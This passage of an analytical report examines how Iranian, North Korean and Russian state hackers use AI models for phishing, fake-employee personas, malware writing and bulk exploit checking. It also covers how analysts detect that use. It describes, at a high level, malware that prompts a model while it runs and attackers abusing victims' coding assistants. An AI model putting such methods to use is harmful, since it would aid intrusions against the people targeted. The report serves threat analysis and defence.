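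In the same interview, Smeets said experts were divided over whether AI would find only some types of flaw and leave the most valuable ones to people. That doubt is weaker now that models find flaws that years of expert review missed. But if Smeets is right that most operations don't need zero-days, AI would be making flaws easier to find when attackers already have plenty. Iran might still gain a lot, because it has mostly relied on flaws that other people found.

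**Toolsets** are where AI can replace the most labor. Smeets said a model that could do a mid-level engineer's work would change his mind about AI, because a system that writes a company's software can also write malware. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Testing is harder to hand over to AI. WannaCry spread very well but couldn't match payments to victims, a flaw that a careful test might have caught. A model could probably run such a test on ordinary Windows computers, but to test Stuxnet, the United States and Israel had to rebuild part of the Iranian plant with centrifuges from Libya.

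**Infrastructure** costs money even for simple work. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on servers and other infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 American election. North Korea already rents hundreds of servers. AI can set up servers and map a target's network faster, but someone must still pay for the servers and hide who rents them.

Smeets also includes cyber ranges, the practice networks on which hackers train, among the factors. Many European states have spent a few million on theirs, while the US Army is investing about a billion dollars in one. He considers real operations better training than any range. Iranian and North Korean hackers get plenty of that experience, which a newcomer would lack even with a good AI model.

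**Organization** is the element that AI changes least. Some European cyber commands may operate only in wartime, so their hackers get little practice and have reason to leave for other jobs. When Smeets gave the interview, the Dutch command had never carried out an operation on its own. Iranian and North Korean hackers work all year, but they have other organizational problems that better software wouldn't solve. Some of the Iranian intelligence ministry's hackers, for example, put their own profits first. Horowitz notes that such governments might still adopt AI eagerly, because autocrats don't trust their own people and like to hand work to algorithms.

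How much each element matters depends on the goal. Smeets compares two thefts of a handbag from a car. A thief who will take any bag can walk down a dark street with a hammer. A thief who wants one particular bag from a moving car at 2 p.m. has to find the car, get close to it and succeed on the first try. AI makes it easier to try many cars, and it could make up for much of what a weak unit lacks in the first kind of theft. The second kind still depends heavily on planning, information about the target and people in the right place.

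### Will AI narrow the gap or widen it?

These accounts lead to opposite predictions. The leveling prediction is that AI replaces skills poorer states lack, so they catch up. The widening prediction is that states that are already skilled and well organized get more out of AI, so they pull further ahead. Which prediction is right is still an open question for AI in general. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers, asked whether AI with broadly human-level abilities would mainly "democratize destructive capabilities".

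Horowitz predicted in 2018 that military AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies if it closely resembled commercial AI. If it depended instead on secret military research, or on computing power that few could afford, he expected rich states to extend their lead. Hacking looks much more like the first case, since the models that help a bank's programmers also help someone attacking the bank.

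*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes the fullest case for the widening prediction. It studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses almost everywhere. Armies benefit from such a technology only after many people, mostly in civilian industry, have learned to work with it. Inventing or using it early isn't enough. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies.

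In 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could learn Russian marching orders from unprotected communications, and they took 100,000 prisoners. Russia's military had funded research and trained scientists, but it couldn't create a whole industry. Ding and Dafoe also compared Russia's submarines with Britain's to check whether Russia was behind in everything. The gap was much smaller there, because a submarine fleet needs a fairly small group of specialists.

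A hacking force seems more like the submarine fleet than the national telephone system. North Korea needs only a few hundred or a few thousand hackers who know how to use AI, not thousands of companies, and it already trains hackers. The electricity case is therefore weaker evidence for the widening prediction in hacking than in whole armies. But even Russia's submarines depended on German engines, which Russia could no longer get once the war began. Either program could likewise lose foreign models it reaches through accounts, though nobody can take back an open-weight model once a program has downloaded it.

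Ding and Dafoe also caution that one case proves little. Both predictions may be true at once. AI could turn novices into competent hackers while the strongest agencies, with better models and more experience, improve even faster.

### What would settle the question

North Korea's quick adoption of AI fits both the view that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak hacking groups, since AI is cheap, and the view that it widens the gap, since North Korea's hackers are already skilled. A better test is to compare strong and weak groups after the same model becomes free to everyone. The weaker groups should improve more if AI replaces skill, but if using AI well takes skill, the groups that already write their own tools should adopt it first and gain the most.

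Better English in Iranian phishing emails is weak evidence of whether AI narrows or widens the gap between weaker and leading programs, because it would be expected either way. Strong evidence of narrowing would be Iranian hackers regularly finding their own zero-days or damaging machinery in a controlled way, or a government with no hacking record suddenly running competent operations. If the weaker programs only did more of what they already did while the leading ones took on harder targets, that would support the view that the gap is widening.

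The leading programs are hard to observe, however. Smeets told Hear This Idea that Western security firms rarely publish reports on Western hackers, partly because they mostly see their own clients' networks and partly because they may not want to expose an allied operation. The best agencies also use the simplest method that works and save their advanced ones until they need them. Progress is therefore easier to see in weak groups than in strong ones, and the gap between them could appear to narrow in the public record while it was actually growing.

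## How do outsiders learn that state hackers are using AI?

Almost everything the public knows about hackers' use of AI comes from AI companies' records of accounts on their own models, traces of AI use in malware and documents, servers that hackers failed to protect, and the networks of their victims. Google publishes more than most because it has access to several of these sources. It makes the AI model Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins.

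### Account records

An AI company can read what its users type, but it first has to work out which of them are hackers. Microsoft described one method in February 2024, when it and OpenAI published their findings on five state hacking groups that had used AI models. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and knew much of the internet infrastructure they worked from. It shared information about activity from that infrastructure with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its models. The companies shut down accounts belonging to groups including Kimsuky and Crimson Sandstorm, which is connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

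This method finds groups that Microsoft already knows, on connections it has linked to them. A new group, or a known one using a connection Microsoft hasn't linked to it, looks like any other customer. Microsoft called the five groups a sample and limited its conclusions to the models it monitored closely.

AI companies can sometimes learn a lot from hackers' requests. MuddyWater, one of the Iranian intelligence ministry's groups, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. Google used these details to disrupt the group's campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

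Account records show what hackers asked for, but rarely what they did with the answer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists had asked Gemini for help with articles and other material, but that the company had not found any of the results in circulation. Account records are therefore good evidence that a program has obtained an AI tool, but weaker evidence that it has made the tool part of its operations.

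### Traces in malware and documents

The clearest evidence is malware that calls an AI model while it runs. The Russian group Fancy Bear (also called APT28) used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in 2025. It contains instructions for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and sends them through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anyone with a copy of the malware can read the instructions, so its use of AI is hard to dispute.

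More often, hackers use AI before they send anything out, and analysts have to rely on traces left in the files. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used in Ukraine, contained comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. The hackers had probably asked a model for useless code as camouflage, and the model had labeled it. The South Korean security firm Genians found decoy documents from Kimsuky whose hidden file data named opencode, an AI coding agent. Some still had "(temporary value)" where a real figure belonged, according to Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*.

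Other traces are weaker evidence of AI use. Genians had earlier examined two Kimsuky decoys from March 2026. Their metadata listed a common programming library for making Word files as the author, and both were created in the first minute after 5 a.m., 13 days apart. The times suggest a scheduled job, but scheduled jobs long predate language models. Genians' case for AI in those decoys depends more on their similar structure and writing style.

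A hacker who proofreads can remove all of these traces, so a clean file is no evidence that its author worked without AI.

### The hackers' own servers

Genians' best evidence came from a server that Kimsuky used to control infected computers. The company's analysts spent months on the logs and found three programs for running AI models on the user's own hardware. One of them, Ollama, had left key files that appear only after someone starts the program. Logged keystrokes also showed that an operator typed a question in Korean about switching off a feature of Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google, and pasted the English into ChatGPT. OpenAI could in principle have seen that question, but no AI company could have seen the models running on the server.

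Genians found no sign that Kimsuky was training its own models. It recovered a request to check some material for exposed passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, but had no record that anyone had submitted the request to an AI. At least one retelling left out that caveat. In *The Offline Turn*, the pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76 cited the request to argue that North Korean hackers already routinely use AI to query stolen documents.

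A hacker's server can link a tool to its victims, which account records seldom do. In November 2026 Google described a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server (Riley 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The program compared web software before and after each security fix, had AI models write exploits for the flaws it found, and ran them automatically. The same server held data stolen from victims. But investigators find only the servers that hackers leave open, and one server may reflect one person's habits.

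### Victims' networks

Investigators who respond to a break-in can sometimes reconstruct how the attacker used AI. Mandiant found that an attacker who was probably after money had stolen thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The attacker had combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions for AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

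The prompt and instructions are much better evidence than the speed, because ordinary scripts are fast too.

Evidence from victims' networks is also lopsided. Riley reports that unrestricted autonomous tools leave a noisy trail, so they are easier to notice than a person who asks a chatbot for advice. If hackers use AI only to choose targets or polish emails, nothing in the victim's network may show it.

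### A zero-day that AI probably wrote

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit, a Python script, got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It worked only for attackers who already had a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. Google did not name the groups or the tool.

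Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, so its own account records were probably no help. The published evidence was mostly the style of the script, which had many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. The script also contained an invented severity score.

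The severity score is the best clue that a language model helped write the exploit. Security analysts rate published flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, but nobody had published this flaw, so its score had no official source. A criminal gains little by scoring a secret exploit, whereas a language model trained on thousands of public write-ups that include scores may add one by default. Still, a person could have worked out the score with a public calculator, copied the layout of an older script, or wanted to impress partners in the scheme. Tidy code and help menus are weaker clues because many programmers write that way.

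The larger problem is that Google claimed a model both found the flaw and wrote the script, but the script's style is good evidence only for the second claim. A person might have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, and the result would look the same.

The more hackers use AI to write their code, the less an AI-written script shows about whether AI also found the flaw. Suppose AI finds 10 percent of criminals' zero-days, and 99 percent of those come with AI-written scripts. If only 10 percent of the hackers who find flaws themselves use AI for the script, an AI-written script raises the chance that AI found the flaw from 10 to about 52 percent. If 90 percent of them do, the chance rises only to about 11 percent. By September 2026 Google's advice was to assume that all hackers use AI in some way, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, which is much closer to the second case.

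Google also pointed to the type of flaw. The programmers had written an exception that contradicted their own security check. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling, so they tend to miss such contradictions, while a language model can read the code and notice that it doesn't do what its author meant. That is a fair point, and models are now good enough at finding flaws that the 10 percent above may be far too low. But the tool was open-source, so a patient person could also have found the contradiction by reading the code.

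AI very probably wrote the script and probably helped find the flaw, though the published evidence for the latter is thinner. Google may also have unpublished evidence. Axios worded the claim more cautiously, saying this "may be the first known case".

Analysts judge Iranian and North Korean code in the same way, including one of Handala's disk-wiping scripts. The method also misses cases. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told reporters that for every zero-day it could trace to AI there were "probably many more out there", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He is probably right, because analysts would have no sign that AI found a flaw if the script exploiting it looked ordinary.

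### Which way the errors push

| Source of error | Effect on apparent AI use | Effect on the measured absorption lag |
|---|---|---|
| American companies can't see Chinese or locally run models | Too low | Too long |
| Firms want publicity and sales | Too high | Too short |
| More analysts look for AI each year | Seems to grow too fast | Shrinks over time even if hackers are no quicker |
| Doubtful attribution | Either way | Either way |
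| A finding rests on one firm | Too high if the firm is wrong | Too short if the firm is wrong |

Outsiders may be missing a growing share of state hackers' AI use because it runs on Chinese or local models. If Kimsuky moves its work onto its own servers, American companies will see fewer Kimsuky accounts, and the drop could wrongly suggest that account bans are working.

Firms mostly have an incentive to play up AI because it helps them win publicity and sales. Genians ended its report on Kimsuky's server with a description of its own detection product, and Google mentioned its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws when it announced the zero-day. But Google also sells Gemini, which gives it a reason to play down what hackers get out of that model.

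Growth figures are especially unreliable when more analysts are looking for attacks. If a security company doubles its team and finds twice as many cases, the hackers may not have changed what they do. cyberwarrior76 cites one company's claim that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89 percent, and objects that such companies never publish the totals they calculate these increases from.

Analysts can misattribute an attack even when they have the hacker's own files. In 2025 other hackers published data from an operator they called "Kim". The files showed attacks on South Korea and Taiwan and many Chinese-language tools, and DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) placed the operation somewhere between North Korea and China. If analysts credit a Chinese operator's AI tools to North Korea, they will overestimate how quickly North Korea is adopting AI. Genians had a firmer basis for naming Kimsuky,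 because the operator it studied kept using North Korean spellings even while correcting other typing mistakes.

Findings from a single firm tend to overstate AI use because firms that look for AI and find none seldom publish a report. Genians is still the only source for the account of Kimsuky's local models. Its later report on the opencode decoys fits that account but comes from the same analysts. Court records are better tested, though cyberwarrior76 estimates that they come one to three years after the events.

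### From first use to first report

Late discovery makes a measured lag too long. Suppose, for illustration, that a group starts using a new tool and that each month there is a 20 percent chance that somebody detects it and publishes the finding. The chance that the first report comes in month *k* is 0.8^(*k*−1) × 0.2, and the average of *k* is 1/0.2 = 5. The first report therefore comes on average five months after first use, and treating its date as the date of first use makes the lag about five months too long.

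If the group adopted the tool three months after its release, an observer who counts up to the first report would measure a lag of eight months on average instead of three. About half of such cases would become public within three months of adoption, but 7 percent would still be secret after a year.

The average delay before outsiders detect hackers' use of AI depends heavily on the chance of detection each month. At 5 percent, perhaps more realistic for quiet espionage, the average delay is 20 months. If extra analysts raised the chance from 10 to 20 percent, the average would fall from 10 months to 5, and the hackers would seem to have sped up by five months without doing anything differently.

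Dates in the hackers' files remove some of this delay. Genians published its findings on Kimsuky's March 2026 decoys in August. Anyone measuring the lag can use the March dates from the files instead, although Kimsuky may have made similar decoys earlier that nobody found.

The observed lag is therefore normally an upper bound on the true one. For the same reason, statements that nobody has seen something go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Google wrote that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets, and two months later it published its account of exploit_agent.

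False identification of AI, by contrast, can make the measured lag too short. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a group uses no AI, and that analysts examine ten of its scripts each month and mistake 1 percent of human-written scripts for AI's work. The chance of at least one mistake in a month is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent, so the first false report would come after about ten months on average. If the group took up AI after two years, there would be about a 90 percent chance that a false report had come first. The risk is greatest for tools that a program takes up slowly, because analysts have more time to make the mistake.

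## What does North Korea use AI for?

North Korean hackers use AI mainly to write, impersonate people and program. Their use has grown a great deal since February 2024, when Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) first described state hackers using AI models. Only one of the five groups it covered, Emerald Sleet (Microsoft's name for Kimsuky), was North Korean. According to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), the group had asked a model about flaws that were already public, including one from 2022 in a Windows diagnostic tool.

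By October 2026 Microsoft was tracking AI use in eight North Korean groups and judged that all of them had moved past experimenting. More analysts were looking by then, which probably explains some of the growth. But the evidence had also expanded from mostly chat records in 2024 to include malware, batches of fake documents and a server where hackers ran their own models.

### Eight groups on Microsoft's scale

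Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 29, 2026) sorts the groups into four stages of AI adoption: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), an account of the findings by the security news site IntelFusions, describes emerging groups as still experimenting and operationalized groups as using AI throughout their work. The names of the two middle stages suggest regular use in some parts of the work.

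| Group | Stage | What Microsoft saw |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor) | Operationalized | Recruiters for three fake companies in June 2026 |
| Coral Sleet | Operationalized | A routine for planting malware in private code repositories, since April 2026 |
| Jasper Sleet (remote IT workers) | Operationalized | Résumés, interview answers and whole personas for fake employees |
| Onyx Sleet (Andariel, APT45) | Accelerating | Over 100 lure documents, dozens of them made at a time |
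| Sapphire Sleet | Accelerating | Likely AI help in an August 2026 attack through software written in Rust, a programming language |
| Diamond Sleet | Accelerating | Fake telecom companies with tailored personas |
| Pearl Sleet | Accelerating | Use of ARTEX, an open-source agentic attack framework that Onyx Sleet also took up in late October |
| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | Expanding | Possible AI-generated voice and video |

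The strongest evidence is a set of PDF files that Onyx Sleet made in August and September 2026 to trick South Korean users. Data stored in the files shows that the group produced dozens at a time within minutes, each with details that fit its target. Microsoft thinks an AI platform very likely wrote them. An ordinary script could also have filled names and companies into a template that quickly, so the case for AI is stronger if the wording differs a lot from file to file.

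The published evidence on Jade Sleet is weaker, although the group ranks higher. Between June 8 and 12, its hackers posed as recruiters for an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company and approached people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. They then did the same with two more fake companies, each with its own web domains, social media profiles and industry knowledge. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of the campaign that the group was using generative AI. But a well-staffed unit could have done this without AI by preparing all three companies months earlier and launching them together.

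Microsoft presumably has evidence that it hasn't published, so its ranking is best read as an expert judgment, and a difference of one stage as approximate. The scale also measures how widely a group uses AI, and a group could use it at every step and still steal no more than before.

Jade Sleet's high rank is surprising given what Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer said in a March 2026 podcast (Microsoft, 2026). He said the IT workers had the most freedom to adopt AI early, because they work in scattered cells that each choose their own tools. He thought Jade Sleet and Citrine Sleet were more bureaucratic and probably couldn't just start experimenting with AI. Horowitz's theory would also predict this, since it holds that rigid organizations adopt innovations later. Seven months after the podcast, Jade Sleet was at the top stage alongside the IT workers.

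Jade Sleet may have caught up in those months, or it may have been using AI in March without Microsoft's knowledge. Schlomer said the research was at an early stage. Either way, the IT workers' freedom seems to have given them a head start of months at most.

### How a fake employee uses AI

The IT workers that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet use AI in the most ordinary ways, and researchers have described their methods in the most detail. The scheme is older than today's AI models and goes roughly like this:

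1. The worker builds a false identity. Microsoft found that workers had asked AI models for lists of names that suit a nationality and for matching email formats. They used an AI application called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished headshots. Two résumés for supposedly different people had the same headshot on different backgrounds.
2. The worker looks for a job. AI tools read the postings on freelance sites such as Upwork, as CyberScoop reported, and pick out the skills that employers want. The worker then has a model write a résumé and cover letter to match, and may add a portfolio of AI-made work.
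3. The worker goes through interviews, with AI-written answers and software that disguises an accent. Microsoft has also seen attackers lay a false face over live video.
4. The employer ships a laptop, often to a paid accomplice in the country where the worker claims to live. The accomplice keeps it switched on so that the worker can control it from abroad. AI is little use here, because somebody has to take in the parcel.
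5. The worker does the job. AI translates messages, drafts replies to colleagues, answers technical questions and writes code. It also helps one person keep several fake employees' styles of writing consistent.
6. The worker sends the pay home and sometimes steals from the employer. Microsoft says that Jasper Sleet also uses AI to misuse its access, but its detailed examples are about getting hired and staying hired.

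AI companies have seen the same scheme in their account records. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts the company banned in early 2025 because their behavior matched what Microsoft and Google had reported about North Korean IT workers. A few months later, OpenAI (2025) banned more accounts that had produced material for remote job applications around the world. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, so the link to North Korea in these cases is only probable.

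Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used its model, Claude, to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies in the United States. By then, the security firm CrowdStrike had counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in a year, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft had suspended 3,000 of the workers' email accounts.

AI probably changes the scheme most by helping workers do the job after they are hired. A developer who can't do the work or write to colleagues may not last long, however good the résumé. Microsoft found that AI lets the workers meet expectations even in fields they don't know. North Korea could therefore place people with less training, and each of them could hold more jobs.

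Interviews still seem to be a weak point for North Korean IT workers. Microsoft still advises employers to be suspicious of a candidate who can't appear on camera in several interviews, which would be of little use if all of these workers had convincing live deepfakes.

### Writing malware and sorting through known flaws

Other groups use AI for technical work, most clearly Coral Sleet, which uses AI coding tools to write and improve its malware and to rewrite it in new forms. In the code of OtterCookie, one of the group's programs, Microsoft found green check marks, red crosses and chatty comments about what the code would do "for now". These features are common in code written by chatbots and rare in malware written by people.

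Coral Sleet also used AI agents to prepare whole attacks. The agents helped create websites for fake companies, set up servers and test the malware. Since April 2026 the group has had a routine for inserting malware into private repositories, the online folders where programmers keep and share their code. A programmer who trusts a repository will run what is in it. Microsoft thinks the group very likely built this routine with an AI development platform, though AI may have no part in running it.

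A suspected North Korean group that Google described in November 2026 and calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE combined AI-assisted deception with abuse of its victims' own coding assistants, Reddy reports. Coding assistants can give hackers access because programmers let them read and run code on their machines. Hackers who exploit one don't need a strong model of their own.

APT45, which Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet, applied AI to flaws that were already public. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through catalogued flaws one by one and check demonstration exploits, the sample code that researchers publish to prove that a flaw is real. The group had almost certainly automated the process, given the number and similarity of the prompts.

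Sample exploits often need fixing before they work, and someone has to find out which ones are worth fixing. If, for illustration, the group sent 3,000 prompts and each saved an analyst ten minutes, the total saving would be 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

APT45 could use such a collection to attack whatever unpatched software a target has. North Korea's hackers took up EternalBlue quickly in 2017, but they probably relied on RiskSense's reconstruction of it. A team that can check and repair exploits in bulk depends less on others publishing finished ones. The prompts show a serious effort to build a stock of exploits, but Google didn't link the prompts to any victim, so it's unclear how many of the exploits APT45 has used.

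Google found APT45 using AI in bulk for exploits, and Microsoft found it doing the same for lures. Because the two companies studied the group from different positions, their findings together make APT45's middle rank on Microsoft's scale more believable than either finding would alone.

### Who makes the decisions?

According to IntelFusions, Microsoft concluded in October that people still direct North Korea's operations and that none of the groups is fully autonomous. In March, Microsoft had similarly reported that hackers in general still chose their goals and targets and decided when to release malware, while AI sped up the work in between. It had not seen hackers use AI agents on a large scale, which it attributed to the agents' unreliability and the risk of something going wrong during an operation.

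OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. North Korea's hackers still send fake job offers and infected documents, as they did before they had AI. This fits Horowitz's theory, under which we would expect hackers to adopt assistants before agents.

A group could automate most of its work and still count as "human-directed", so the label doesn't show how many people an operation needs. Coral Sleet's AI agents, for example, carried out several steps in a row after a person gave them a goal.

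### Kimsuky's own AI workshop

Kimsuky's use of AI is the easiest to follow over time. In July 2025, the group attacked a South Korean defense-related institution using an AI-generated image of a fake ID, according to Genians, which found the attack (The Korea Times, *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions*, 2025). By 2026, the security firm Kaspersky had found code that looked AI-written in new Kimsuky tools, including the group's first backdoor in Rust (*Kimsuky APT43 analysis of the new PebbleDash AppleSeed toolset*, 2026).

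The most revealing evidence is the Kimsuky server that Genians described in August 2026, which had three programs for running AI models locally. The operator had turned on a feature in one of them, GPT4All, that searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages and has the model use them to answer questions.

A local model could read stolen files without anyone outside finding out, which could be more useful to a spy agency than better phishing emails. Genians found the database file that GPT4All creates when it is set up to read a user's files, so the operator had probably connected some documents. Genians' account doesn't establish that they were stolen.

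The same server held speech-to-text software, which could be used to transcribe recordings of calls and meetings, and a Korean tutorial on using it. It also held components for building AI agents in C#, the programming language the operator was using, and for running models on graphics cards. The logs also show the use of Cursor, an AI coding tool, to test whether the group's malware was uploading information correctly.

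All this was fairly basic. The operator had saved beginners' guides from Korean blogs, including introductions to building simple AI models. Genians judged that Kimsuky was learning to use existing AI in its attacks.

A month later, Genians found that hackers had used AI in real attacks. It examined 13 malicious files from August 11 to 19, 2026, disguised as insurance bills, loan notices and similar business documents. When a victim opened one, it usually displayed a harmless decoy while the malware ran. There were 29 decoy files, but many were renamed copies, and only 11 were different documents.

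Four of the 11 listed opencode, the AI coding agent, as their creator. All four had the same creation time, exactly noon in Korea on August 16. A script may have filled in such a round time, so it is poor evidence of when the group made them, but the shared time suggests that software produced them together.

Another four decoys came from a web browser running without a window, and their creation times fell within about 18 minutes. Genians thinks a model wrote them as web pages that the browser then turned into PDFs. An ordinary template could also have produced them, since some were more than 80 percent identical. The last three came from Adobe Illustrator and Microsoft Excel, and one dated from April. So AI almost certainly made four of the decoys, may have made four more, and probably had no part in the last three.

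Kimsuky was careless with the decoys it made using AI coding agents, leaving unfilled placeholders in as many as nine places. Three of the malicious files displayed only an error message instead of a decoy. The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026) reported that this was the first time Genians had seen Kimsuky use a coding agent in an attack.

### Is Kimsuky really behind the others?

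Microsoft put Kimsuky last of the eight groups, but Genians found the group running its own models and gathering components for AI agents. Microsoft may have missed much of this work. It sees its customers' email and computers, and it cooperates with OpenAI, but a local model on a hacker's server leaves no trace in any of those places.

There is also a good case that the lag is real. Microsoft's scale measures how far a group has made AI part of its work, and a group still reading beginners' guides wouldn't rank high on it. Genians itself judged that Kimsuky was at the research stage, which fits Microsoft's second-lowest stage quite well. The decoys with unfilled placeholders also look like the work of people new to the tool. Coral Sleet, by contrast, was already using agents to prepare attacks by March.

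Kimsuky may also have less to gain from AI. Microsoft noted that AI use was most evident in operations that raise money, where more activity brings in more money. A spy trying to win one particular official's trust gains less from sending a hundred extra emails. Kimsuky's August decoys weaken this explanation a little, because they targeted financial and corporate staff, a wider range of people than its usual diplomats and academics.

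The two companies' evidence can be compared only on lures. Microsoft found a little over 100 from Onyx Sleet in two months, or about 1.6 a day. Genians found eight Kimsuky documents that AI may have made among files from nine days of attacks, or about 0.9 a day. Counting only the four opencode documents lowers that to about 0.4. These rates are very rough because each company counted only what it happened to find, but they don't show a wide gap between Kimsuky and Onyx Sleet, which ranks one stage above it.

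Kimsuky therefore probably does lag the top groups in everyday use of AI, but Microsoft's ranking probably understates how much Kimsuky has prepared. Genians looked at only one group, so its findings can't show how the groups compare. The others may have similar servers that nobody has found.

Kimsuky was the first North Korean group known to have used an AI model, but if Microsoft's order is right, it was also the slowest of the eight to make AI part of its work. It had access by February 2024 at the latest and was still learning in 2026. The operator whose server Genians studied was still typing questions into ChatGPT, so losing its accounts in 2024 may not have pushed the group toward models that nobody could take away.

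## What does Iran use AI for?

Iranian hackers began using AI at about the same time as North Korea's, mostly to research people, write to them and get help with code. The first public case, in February 2024, was Crimson Sandstorm, a Revolutionary Guards group that had asked for help with phishing emails and programming. OpenAI closed its accounts at the same time as Kimsuky's. Iran's propagandists use AI at least as heavily as its hackers.

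OpenAI reported additional Iranian users that October, according to Recorded Future's July 2026 study, *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*. CyberAv3ngers, the Guards' group that tampers with industrial equipment, had used ChatGPT to research programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Another group, Storm-0817, had used it to translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian while choosing targets.

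In January 2025 Google reported that more than 40 state-backed hacking groups from at least 20 countries had used its Gemini model (SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*). More than ten were Iranian, and APT42 alone sent about 30 percent of the Iranian prompts, according to AI CERTs' *Iran APT42 shows rising nation-state AI abuse*. Google ranked Iranian groups as the heaviest users of Gemini among state-backed groups, but it found only "productivity gains" and no new abilities.

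That ranking is weak evidence of skill. Chinese hackers can do much of their work on Chinese models, where Google can't see it, and beginners often ask more questions than experts.

### Studying people before writing to them

APT42 specializes in slow, careful impersonation and uses AI to help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* (February 2026) describes how APT42 used Gemini in late 2025. The hackers looked up an organization's official email addresses and researched possible business partners to find a believable reason to get in touch. They then gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would make the person reply. They also used the model to translate and to explain unfamiliar phrases.

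Google says that state hackers increasingly use AI for "rapport-building phishing", in which they keep up a believable conversation over many messages before sending anything harmful. Its published findings on APT42 describe the group using Gemini to prepare for such conversations, but it is less clear whether Gemini also wrote the group's messages. Recorded Future cites an earlier case that comes closer to AI-written conversation. In June 2025, Educated Manticore, a group that overlaps with APT42, used AI tools to write emails and WhatsApp messages to Israeli technology and cybersecurity experts.

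By 2026 some Iranian operators had gone from asking AI about single targets to processing them in bulk. One built an automated system that profiled hundreds of Israelis inside and outside government, as well as Jewish organizations abroad, according to *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*, The Jerusalem Post's account of Anthropic's findings. Two other operators used Claude to profile 6,388 Iranians in a year.

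That is about 17 people a day, which a small office could manage without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a better example of the labor AI saves. An Iranian unit had Claude go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then picked 39 opposition accounts to watch. People would have needed far longer to do the same work.

### Writing malware

APT42 also used Gemini to write and debug code and to research ways of exploiting software. By September 2026, it was using AI models to help build the infrastructure for its attacks and to experiment with taking apart software licensing systems, apparently to get around companies' defenses (ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), published that month, calls the group CALANQUE ION.

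MuddyWater is the clearest case of AI-written code in an Iranian operation. In 2025, Google caught the group asking Gemini for help with scripts. On January 26, 2026, the security firm Group-IB first saw a new MuddyWater campaign, which it named Operation Olalampo, against targets in the Middle East and North Africa. The hackers sent tailored phishing emails to deliver four new malware families, called CHAR, GhostFetch, GhostBackDoor and HTTP_VIP.

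CHAR is a backdoor written in Rust. Group-IB found emojis in four of its debug strings, the messages programmers use to track what a program is doing. It concluded, much as Microsoft did about North Korea's OtterCookie, that the hackers had used a model to write parts of the program and forgotten to clean up afterward. Recorded Future cites such traces only for CHAR, and MuddyWater was writing its own malware long before it had AI. Operation Olalampo is therefore good evidence that AI helped write one program, but much weaker evidence that it helped write all four of the operation's programs.

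Three other security firms found similar traces in code from other groups they linked to Iran. Zscaler found emojis and other telltale characters in malware that a group it called Dust Specter used against Iraq's foreign ministry. Check Point found signs of AI in MiniFast, a backdoor from Nimbus Manticore, a Guards-linked group that sends fake job offers. The French firm HarfangLab examined a campaign it called RedKitten, in which hackers sent Iranian activists spreadsheets that supposedly listed protesters killed in the January 2026 crackdown. HarfangLab thought that the hackers had built everything quickly with AI, but that AI "could not compensate for an apparent hasty integration and lack of deep technical understanding".

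That is the most useful of the four verdicts because it is about how good the result was. RedKitten's hackers launched a working campaign while the killings were still in the news, but the code showed that they only partly understood it. HarfangLab did not firmly identify them, though the hackers' methods resembled those of a group aligned with the Guards.

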